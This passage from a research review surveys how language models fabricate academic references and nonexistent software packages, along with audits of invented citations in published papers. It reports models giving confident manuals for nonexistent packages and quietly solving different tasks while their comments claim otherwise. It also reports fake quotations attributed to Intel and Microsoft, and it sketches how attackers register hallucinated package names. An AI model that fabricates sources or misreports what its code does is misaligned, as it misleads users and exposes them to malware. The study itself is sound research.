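The right-hand column is probably closer to the share of references that don't exist. Naser had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for a sample of references, and 71 of the 75 that scored between 65 and 79 were real. References in that band make up 58% of what the stricter cut-off counts as hallucinations, so many of the "hallucinations" in the middle column are real papers with a garbled title, author or year. Naser also tested only small and mid-sized models, leaving out the largest ones and those specialized in reasoning.

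At the stricter cut-off, the rate was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes this order to how much of each field's literature gets into training data. All ten models also did worse when the prompt asked for recent work. The rate was 74.1%, compared with 55.0% for foundational papers.

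Those last two figures are hard to reconcile with the 41.7% rate for all 69,557 references, because both are well above it and an average can't be lower than everything that goes into it. The discrepancy probably comes from another task, described in the paper's appendix, in which the models picked five papers from a supplied list. If the total includes those answers, the table understates how often the models invented references from memory. This would make GPT-5 mini's rate in particular look lower, because it gave fewer than half as many references as most of the others, so picks from the list would make up more of its total. Naser instead suggests that the GPT-5 models cite only when they are confident. Naser doesn't give a separate rate for the supplied-list task, which would have been useful evidence on how models choose from fixed options.

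The experiment also had a control condition, in which the prompt asked all ten models to explain the same topics but told them not to cite papers, authors or references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser concludes that the hallucination results from the request to cite and isn't an intrinsic tendency. The control can't support that conclusion, because it shows only that the models followed the instruction not to cite. A better control would have said nothing about references.

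Naser found two simple ways to pick out real references. The first was to compare models. Titles that only one model gave matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models gave. The second was to repeat the prompt to a single model. Titles that appeared in only one of three runs matched 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. The supplied-list task may have inflated these figures too, since models choosing from the same real papers would often agree. But *GhostCite*, which had no such task, also found that real titles recurred more often. About 51% of the real titles GPT-5 gave across repeated runs were repeats, compared with 4% of the invented ones. Both methods, however, discard real but obscure papers, which may be the ones a researcher most needs help finding.

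A third method needs no extra queries. Naser trained a classifier on features of the reference's text, such as title length and the number of authors. It would rate an invented reference as more suspicious than a real one about 88% of the time. This fell to 83% on average for models whose references it hadn't seen in training, and to 67% for Kimi K2.5. One clue was "et al.", which appeared in only 5% of invented references but 22% of real ones.

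### Anatomy of an invented reference

Xu, Qiu and colleagues came across a typical fabricated reference in a paper from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly published by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023. The researchers searched Google Scholar and other major databases and found no such article. They judge from the reference's form that a language model wrote it, though they don't know which one.

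The title combines watermarking with source code protection, a plausible subject for a real paper. Nothing in the wording shows that it is fabricated.

The authors' names are so common that a reader who searched for them would find many people but nothing useful. Walters and Wilder found that other fabricated references use the names of real researchers. Models seem prone to getting authors wrong even when the rest of a reference is correct. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) tested references on 50 computer science topics and found that the author field was the least accurate for every model. Topaz and colleagues found that when models named a real paper but got the authors wrong, they typically kept the correct first author and made up the others.

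The journal usually looks like the most trustworthy part of an invented reference because it tends to be real. In Walters and Wilder's study, only 2% of the invented articles were attributed to an invented journal.

The year, 2023, is fairly recent, which is a warning sign. In *GhostCite*, models invented 28% of the references they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025. A model can write any year, including years from which its training data contains few or no papers.

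This reference has no identifier, but many invented references include a DOI, a code that leads to a publication's page online. Of the 33 DOIs that Linardon and colleagues tested on invented references, 12 led nowhere and 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Models can also attach the wrong identifier to a real title. One model in the biomedical study gave the exact title of a published paper on fat tissue and heart disease, but with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. A working link therefore doesn't prove that a reference is real unless the titles also match.

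This mixture of real and invented parts fits the argument about facts that appear rarely in training data. A journal's name appears in thousands of references, while a DOI belongs to a single paper and usually can't be guessed from the paper's title.

### Newer models and models with search

The most recent results are better, though uneven. In the biomedical study, the five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. That test was unusually hard because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference had itself been a fabrication, so there may have been no obvious real paper to supply. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked the model for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, again without search. They could verify 78.3%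 of the references at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. Most of the improvement came from a drop in references with no acceptable match, from 12.4% to 6.8%. On a topic in cosmology, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that all of ChatGPT Pro 5.5's references were perfect, but there were only a few dozen. Models from mid-2025 got 211 out of 641 perfect.

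Some models now almost never invent sources in a related task, citing statutes from memory. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law published in November, found that Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692, while the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. Statutes are an easier case than papers because their sections are usually numbered in sequence, so a model that misremembers a number will often cite another section that exists. In classification terms, this is a valid but wrong label, and checking that the section exists can't detect it.

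All these experiments test a model on its own, most of them without search, so they don't measure what authors publish. Zhao and colleagues regard the rates as a likely upper bound because people catch some fabricated references before publication. Audits of published papers find much lower rates.

Giving models a search tool reduces fabricated references but doesn't eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems with search, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which suggests they never existed. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. *GhostCite* found no average benefit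 from search, but it turned search on through a third-party service instead of using each developer's own search tools.

Models that can search still make errors in references, mostly in the details. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash search access and asked them for complete bibliographic entries for 931 real papers, given each paper's title and first author. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct, though just 1.8% of the fields were invented and 10.1% were missing information. Accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for very recent ones, which suggests that the models still relied heavily on memory. When the models revised their entries against records fetched by an ordinary program, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

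A reference can also be real and accurate but fail to support the claim it is cited for. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe a model that cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Their hallucination rate counts both this kind of error and nonexistent sources. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was about 60% without search and about 30% with it. *ReCite* (September 2026) describes fabricated references as largely solved by retrieval and unsupportive citations as an open problem.

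In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in research reports written by 14 models with search. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Support fell when models could search more. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate dropped from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The support rates may be too low, because the language model judging the citations counted uncertain cases as failures, and each citation had to support every uncited sentence before it in the passage, even if the model that wrote the report hadn't meant it to. But the same rules applied at every search depth, so they don't obviously explain the decline.

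Using another model to check the references is not yet dependable. *Is this Citation on Point?* (August 2026) gave leading models legal citations that concerned the right topic but made a different point. The models accepted them 40% to 63% of the time.

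## Prompting experiments on code: nonexistent packages and impossible requests

A software package that a model invents can become real, because anyone may publish one under the same name. This usually doesn't happen with invented papers, since nobody has much reason to write them.

Most software is built partly from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have written and shared, for example to draw charts or read spreadsheets. Most packages for the Python language are on a registry called the Python Package Index (PyPI), which lists about 857,000 names. Most for JavaScript are on npm, which lists about 4.2 million. Typing `pip install` or `npm install` followed by a name installs whatever the registry holds under that name, and this can run the package's code immediately.

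If nobody has registered the name, the command fails and does no harm. But anyone with an email address can register one, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, according to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). An attacker can ask a model for code many times, collect the names that don't exist, publish malicious packages under them and wait for programmers to follow the same advice. This is usually called "slopsquatting". Andrew Nesbitt recalls in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the term in April 2025. They had been discussing how a registry's log of failed requests would show which invented names were most worth taking.

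### How often models invent packages

The baseline comes from *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

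The name a program uses to import a package may differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, Python code that uses `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`. The researchers therefore looked for install commands in the answers, and also asked each model twice which packages were needed, once showing it the code and once the original prompt. They compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

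The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of these didn't exist. The three commercial models, all versions of GPT, had an average rate of 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for the 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the best open model's rate was 13.63%.

The models often repeated the package names they invented. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. In *GhostCite*, by contrast, GPT-5 rarely repeated invented references. Package names may repeat more because they are short and often follow from the task, which leaves fewer plausible options. Repeating the prompt helps to identify invented references, but it would miss many invented packages. Comparing models should work better, since 81% of the invented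 names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

Spracklen and colleagues also tested some simple explanations for the invented names. Misspelling can't explain most of them, because only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one. Outdated knowledge can explain very few, because only 0.17% had belonged to packages no longer on PyPI. A further 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, which is like assigning a code from the wrong coding system. Most of the rest seem to be entirely made up.

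Three of the four models tested were more than 75% accurate at judging whether Python package names they had suggested earlier were valid. CodeLlama did worse because it called nearly every name valid. But having a model check its own answer and try again up to five times lowered the fabrication rate only slightly, from 16.1% to 13.0% for one DeepSeek model and from 26.3% to 25.5% for CodeLlama. Retraining on valid examples lowered the DeepSeek model's rate to 2.7%, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

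### The 2026 replication

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The first version of the paper, in May, reported that 4.6% to 6.1% of the package names didn't exist. In November Churilov checked the names against the live registries and corrected the range to 3.6% to 5.0%. The largest correction involved valid code in which the earlier method had mistaken import names like `cv2` for package names.

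The rate fell for open models, at least for the best of them. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, invented 4.8% of its package names, against an average of 21.7% for open models in 2024. The lowest rate overall, 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, was practically the same as GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier.

That match is looser than it looks, because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models to list packages, while Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the answers. The old prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates look better. The results still show that the problem had not gone away by spring 2026.

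Small models remain much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and 24.7% of the Python packages they named didn't exist. Retrieving real package names lowered this to 11.5%. The rate also depends on the counting method here, since counting Python's built-in modules, which need no installation, as nonexistent packages would have given 32.3% instead of 24.7%.

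Abstention complicates the ranking of the five newer models. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names, 5.0%, but the lowest share of answers containing one, 2.2%, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

There were 104 names that all five models invented, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of models from four developers. More than half of these names differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and that every developer trains on much the same tutorials. If so, the models learned these errors from their training text. The theorems of Kalai and colleagues don't cover this cause, because they assume that the text contains no mistakes.

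Churilov had meant to keep the list of shared names private, but it was public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. This gave some evidence about whether attackers use such names. During that time, somebody registered one of the 104 names on the corrected list, and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, which nobody had published as a list, were also registered. The rate was about 1% in both groups, but with groups this small, only a large effect of publication would have been detectable. At least one of the new packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware.

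Larger attacks are hard to link to hallucinated package names. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes a campaign that put more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. Despite the headline, the article leaves open the possibility that the attacker generated the names at random, and it doesn't trace them to any model's output.

### When the user supplies the name

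In Churilov's experiment the models mostly chose the packages themselves. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, also tested prompts that named them. They first gave six models 189 ordinary programming tasks, mostly involving well-known libraries, and none of the 1,134 resulting programs imported a nonexistent package. They then wrote 100 prompts that named obscure or invented libraries, and 244 of the 600 resulting programs imported a nonexistent package. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 24 of the 100 prompts, the fewest of the six, and DeepSeek-v4-pro for 51.

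One of these prompts asked for code that clusters data using a library called `pyzenith`, and all six models imported it. The researchers had to count it as a real package because somebody had registered the name in December 2025, after the models' training data ended. PyPI describes it as a framework for optimizing machine learning models, and it may well be legitimate. The models probably knew nothing about it, though looking up the name can't confirm this.

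Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, built a benchmark of 270 requests like this, all impossible to satisfy, and tested 17 open models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests name a package, compiler setting or language feature that doesn't exist. Others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory, however many items there are. A smaller group contains misspelled package names, packages from the wrong language and familiar exercises with a twist.

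They also wrote 91 solvable controls, each a small edit of an impossible request. One control replaces an invented package with a real one. Without controls, a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

#### Could a perfect debugger fix it?

An ordinary programming test can't tell fabricated code from code with a bug, since both fail it. Dasu and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it refers to.

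A program that sorts a list using quicksort, a standard method, but stops one item too early has a code error, because the method exists and the debugger only has to move a boundary. Importing `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a code hallucination. No such module exists, so the debugger would have to replace the import rather than repair the lines around it. A program described as using the "Jordan-Perron breakthrough" to factor large numbers quickly is also a code hallucination, because the breakthrough never happened.

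The debugger test defines hallucination more narrowly than some earlier work does. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) counts code that conflicts with the user's requirements as a kind of hallucination, even if everything the code refers to is real. Under this test, much of that code would count as an error. Cases where a model picks a real function that is wrong for the job are harder to classify. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could satisfy some reading of the request, and a hallucination if the model describes behaviour the function doesn't have.

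Their use of "hallucination" is still broader than fabrication, because it includes programs that supposedly do the impossible. The false claim in such a program may be about something real, such as a computer's memory.

#### What the models did

The experiment produced 6,137 responses. Of the responses to impossible requests, 54% were hallucinations and 31% were refusals, which include pointing out the problem and offering a real alternative. The remaining 15% were other sound answers, such as correcting a misspelled name and continuing with the task. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

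The models wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 control responses, so there seems to be plenty of room to make them more cautious before they become annoying. About 5% of the control responses were also hallucinations, typically an invented function attributed to a real package.

Size made a difference, though not the same difference everywhere:

| Model size | All impossible requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that don't exist | npm and Rust packages only |
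|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and over | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. (Rust is another programming language with its own package registry.) Dasu and colleagues conclude that as models get larger, they learn to recognize what is impossible but not what doesn't exist. This is intuitively plausible, since many textbooks cover a famous impossibility result but none list the packages that nobody has written.

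The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. There was still a fall from 88% to 61%, though it was half the size of the other one. The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026, so the table can't separate the effect of size from that of newer training methods. The smaller models also ran in a compressed form, which may have hurt their performance.

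Comparisons within a model family avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated on 69% of the impossible requests, and the 32-billion-parameter version on 37%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, both hallucinated on 46%. Dasu and colleagues point out that the larger one did better on theoretical impossibilities, with 26% against 30%, but the difference is about five requests out of 118. The "theoretical" group also includes invented algorithms, such as "Zeta-Gradient BFS", which are fairly similar to invented packages.

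In Churilov's replication, 4.8% of the packages DeepSeek V3.2 named didn't exist. In this benchmark, nominally the same model went along with all 22 requests for invented npm and Rust packages. The replication measures how often the model makes up a false name, while the benchmark measures how often it accepts one from a user. A low rate on the first is therefore little evidence of a low rate on the second.

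When the models hallucinated, they did so in four ways:

| Behaviour | What the model does | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | Gives complete code with no warning | 66% |
| Hedged compliance | Says the thing may not exist or may be impossible, then writes the code anyway | 19% |
| Task substitution | Quietly solves a different problem or drops a requirement | 13% |
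| Degenerate output | Returns placeholders, repeated text or nothing | 2% |

Hedged compliance, in which a model writes down the reason not to continue and then continues, is the most informative of these for explaining why models invent things. Together with the DeepSeek model's ability to often identify its own false package names, it suggests that some inventions come from how a model uses its information, not from a lack of it. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates hedged in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B. Dasu and colleagues interpret this as two stages of learning, in which a model first notices the problem and only later acts on it. That is plausible, but comparing different models at one point in time can't show how any of them learned.

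Task substitution overlaps with instruction-following failure, because the code may be fine but not what the user asked for. It is also hard to catch, since in 88% of these cases the program would run normally and only the comments or explanation were false.

Nearly all the degenerate outputs that Dasu and colleagues describe came from two reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering. MiniMax-M3 used all 16,384 of its allowed tokens on 28 of the 361 prompts without giving an answer. With eight times as many tokens, it finished 23 of them. Reasoning alone did not produce more refusals. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for the Qwen model of the same size, which doesn't reason first.

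A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified the responses. It received a note explaining why each request was impossible, which could have biased its labels. One of the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand, and the model's labels matched on 94% of the outcomes. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researcher reviewed every disagreement before settling the final labels. The labels matched only 67% of the time on which of the four behaviours a hallucination showed, so the shares in the second table are rough.

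### The manual for dotenv-vault-lite

In one request that Dasu and colleagues wrote, a programmer with a deadline wants to use an npm package called `dotenv-vault-lite` to read environment variables from a file. No package with that name exists on npm. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, often including passwords and access keys. Programmers commonly keep them in a file called `.env`.

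DeepSeek V3.2 responded with instructions for using the package. It gave the install command, a line of code to put at the top of the program, and "advanced usage" options for choosing a different file, setting the text encoding and turning on debugging messages, each with an explanatory comment. It also included a TypeScript version and a security tip about never committing `.env` files to version control. It never suggested that the package might not exist. Of the 17 models, 16 hallucinated on this request.

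The manual is convincing because much of it accurately describes `dotenv`, a real and very popular package that does this job and has the same three options. The model attached these familiar details to the name of a package that doesn't exist, much as invented references usually cite a real journal. Deleting "-vault-lite" throughout would probably give working code, but the model's output would still fail the debugger test because the fix makes the program refer to a different package.

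The security tip is good advice, which makes the response look more careful than it is. If an attacker had registered the package name, a programmer following the manual would install the attacker's code and then give that code access to the password file.

Other responses invented supporting evidence, which gives readers a reason not to check the claims. MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, described a nonexistent package for cleaning up user-supplied web content as a library from Microsoft. The larger gpt-oss model backed a false claim about Intel processors with a quotation that it attributed to Intel's manual.

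### Ordinary names and routine phrasing

The models handled requests with a visible flaw much better. They hallucinated on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94% of those for a correctly spelled but invented npm package. Dasu and colleagues conclude that whether a model refuses a request depends on how suspicious it looks.

Another possible explanation is that handling a misspelled package name takes less information than ruling out a nonexistent package. A model needs information only about the real package to correct the name, which counts as a good answer. To confirm that `dotenv-vault-lite` doesn't exist, it would need a complete list of npm packages, including those published since its training, which a model without search can't have. It can still answer that it doesn't recognize the package, and the benchmark would have accepted this.

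Acceptance also varied by registry, with the models accepting invented Rust packages on 87% of requests, invented Python packages on 63% and invented Java interfaces on 33%. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models. At least 16 of the 17 models accepted the invented package in ten of the 12 npm requests.

Wording also affected the rate. Dasu and colleagues put each request into one of ten frames. The rate was 64% when the frame presented the task as routine work, such as an example "for our internal docs", compared with 44% for "Quick question, how do I…?" and 43% for someone learning the language. Frames that mentioned a deadline or a boss's instructions fell in between, so pressure doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers suggest that a routine task sounds as though somebody has already approved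 it.

This comparison is less reliable than the one between kinds of names, because each request appeared in only one frame, and some frames may have received harder requests. Adjusting for the kind of request did not change the order of the frames, but the 21-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 34 points. Testing every request in every frame would show whether harder requests explain the gap.

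A smaller experiment supports the general pattern. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, wrote 300 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and used a detector to flag suspicious packages. After one retry, the code still contained a flagged package on 0% to 10% of routine prompts and 40% to 73% of prompts designed as bait. These rates are doubtful because half of the flagged names were registered on PyPI. Of those 90 flags, 36 were for `pil`, the name that correct Python code uses to import the real package Pillow.

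All these prompts were written to mislead, so 54% is not an estimate of how often programmers get fabricated code. The rate for routine tasks is probably closer to the zero that Hillah and colleagues measured. Dasu and colleagues also left out closed models, and the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on invented and obscure libraries suggests that closed models may fabricate less often but still do it sometimes.

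Looking up every package before installing it would stop many of these inventions from doing damage, and *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to block invalid names while the model is still writing. But a lookup would not catch a registered package that is wrong for the task. One model recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but the PyPI package of that name is an unrelated machine learning tool from 2015. A lookup would also miss the 18% of hallucinations about plausible nonexistent things in which the model said it was using the invented package but wrote ordinary code using only real ones.

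## Audits of published papers and other public records

Audits of published work count the invented references that authors failed to remove. Most of these audits cover academic papers.

### An audit of 111 million references

In May 2026 Zhao and colleagues reported the largest such audit, which covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint collections, where authors post work without peer review, and from a random 10% of the biomedical journal articles in PubMed Central. The preprint collections were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

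Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked up each title in a combined index of two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove news stories, reports and other non-academic items, and to extract titles again where software had garbled them. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they searched for on Google Scholar. They explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that they accepted a title with no corresponding paper only if at least three other records cited or mentioned it. Otherwise, an invented reference could have counted as real just because Google Scholar had indexed the paper that cited it.

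A search like this still misses some real works, such as articles in obscure journals or with translated titles. The rate of such failures was fairly steady before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the November 2022 rate as a baseline and count only the rise above it, after adjusting for changes in which journals and conferences authors cite. For example, if 0.3% of titles were untraceable then and 0.7% are now, the estimated rate of invented references would be 0.4%.

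| Collection | Papers | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections for 2025. This figure is approximate, partly because their data ended in August and they projected the last four months from an exponential growth curve. Nearly two-thirds of August's total comes from PubMed Central. The researchers seem to have multiplied the sample's count there by ten, since 0.27% of the sample's references would be fewer than 1,000 in a typical month. This is reasonable, but it means a small error in one rate would change the total considerably.

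The method also misses some fabricated references because it checks only titles, so a real title with made-up authors counts as valid. The researchers regard their estimates as a lower bound.

Most affected papers contain few untraceable references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1. The corresponding rises on SSRN were larger, at 7.4 and 2.0 points. This pattern suggests that many authors include one or two bad references, and that wholly machine-written papers are a small part of the problem. Inexperience also seems to matter. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers.

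arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, and Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 of these. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But accepted papers are far more numerous, so an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through. Moderators often see little more than the title and abstract, which makes this a poor measure of how well people can spot invented references. arXiv has since introduced a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University.

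The researchers matched 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing untraceable references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review. The estimate excludes preprints that journals rejected, so journals may stop a larger share of invented references than it suggests.

### What the excess can and cannot show

The excess is good evidence that something made untraceable titles more common after 2022, and language models are the obvious candidate. Subfields of arXiv with more AI-style writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more AI-style writing. The writing scores came from Pangram, a commercial detector, but a published academic method gave a similar correlation of 0.36. These results don't prove that the models wrote the references, since a careless author might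 both use a chatbot for prose and copy references from elsewhere without looking at them.

The excess cannot identify which references a model invented. For any period $t$, Zhao and colleagues estimate the probability that a given untraceable reference is a hallucination as

$$p_t = \frac{\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t + u_0}$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the excess rate and $u_0$ is the baseline rate of untraceable titles. (If the excess is negative, they set it to zero.) With the figures in the example above, this is 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. Anyone who accused an author of using a chatbot because one title was untraceable would then be wrong 43% of the time. To test the formula, eight students searched by hand for 100 untraceable references from each collection, and the share that didn't exist broadly agreed with it.

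The calculation also assumes that ordinary failures stay at their old rate. The estimated excess would be too high if authors began citing more very recent papers, which databases take time to add, and too low if better software helped them avoid typing errors. The students' check makes a large error of either kind unlikely, at least for late 2025.

Even when a reference certainly doesn't exist, the author may not have got it from a chatbot. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues found 16 papers with the same wrong title for AugMix, a well-known study, and traced the likely source to the "cite" button on the peer-review website OpenReview. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, describe a nonexistent paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that has its own entry in Google Scholar. An author could copy that entry in good faith. If a model invented that paper,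 the copied references would still belong in the excess, although the people who copied them may never have used a model.

### Audits of journals and conferences

Other researchers avoid the need for a baseline by checking suspicious references individually. They often report the share of papers with at least one invented reference, which is usually much higher than the share of references that are invented. If 0.3% of references were invented and scattered at random, about 11% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one. In practice, invented references cluster in the same papers, so the actual share is lower.

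In biomedicine, Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University published an audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The group checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, report that the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

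These 4,046 references are 0.004% of those checked, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for the same archive. Part of the gap comes from timing, because the *Lancet* audit starts in January 2023, when invented references were rare. A bigger part probably comes from Topaz's group leaving out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier (HealthDay, 2026). A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's. The excluded references may therefore include most of the invented ones. The group also estimated how many of its flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it missed (Practical Neurology).

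Conference audits cover fewer papers but involve more manual checking. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. The share of papers with an invented reference rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the last of the conferences. They stopped checking a paper once they had found one invented reference, so they don't report what share of all references were invented. In 2026 the ACL chairs checked the final versions of accepted papers and rejected more than 100 for citing literature that didn't exist.

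Xu, Qiu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. Each year from 2020 to 2024, 0.76% to 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference, and in 2025 1.61% did. Their count includes real papers cited with badly wrong titles, which helps explain why the rate was well above zero before chatbots existed. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, ignored minor errors and found no untraceable references in the 2021 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, and no paper mentioned using it for references.

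The best-known figures for two other AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, come from GPTZero. The company sells tools for detecting AI text and invented references, so it has a commercial interest in finding many. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and that its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them. That is 1.1% of papers, close to what the academic audits of AI conferences found, so there is no sign that the company exaggerated.

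The ICLR figures are harder to generalize from. Bienz and colleagues cite an investigation that found at least one hallucination in 60 of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. These were submissions, not accepted papers, and unless the 300 were chosen at random, the 20% rate is weak evidence about the nearly 20,000 other submissions. The ICLR organizers have been rejecting papers with invented references without giving them a full review.

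Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) used the most cautious definition in *Testing Our Foundations*, a computing education study. They started with 113,588 references published since 2021, narrowed them to 464 candidates and confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Of the 30, 13 had no corresponding publication. The other 17 attached false details, including invented author names, to a real title, so Zhao and colleagues' title search would have accepted them.

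| Audit | Share of references | Share of papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.21% to 1.91%, August 2025 | Rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection |
| Topaz's group, *The Lancet* | 0.004%, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.36%, early 2026 |
| Xu, Qiu and colleagues | 0.03%, 2020–2025 | 1.61%, 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Not counted | 2.59%, 2025 |
| GPTZero (sells detection tools) | Not given | 1.1%, NeurIPS 2025 |
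| Bienz and colleagues | Not given | 3.7%, 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | 0.03%, 2021–2026 | 2.3%, 2026 symposium |

The shares of references confirmed by hand as invented are low partly because they average over years when few references were invented. The researchers also closely checked only the references their software had flagged, so they will have missed some invented ones.

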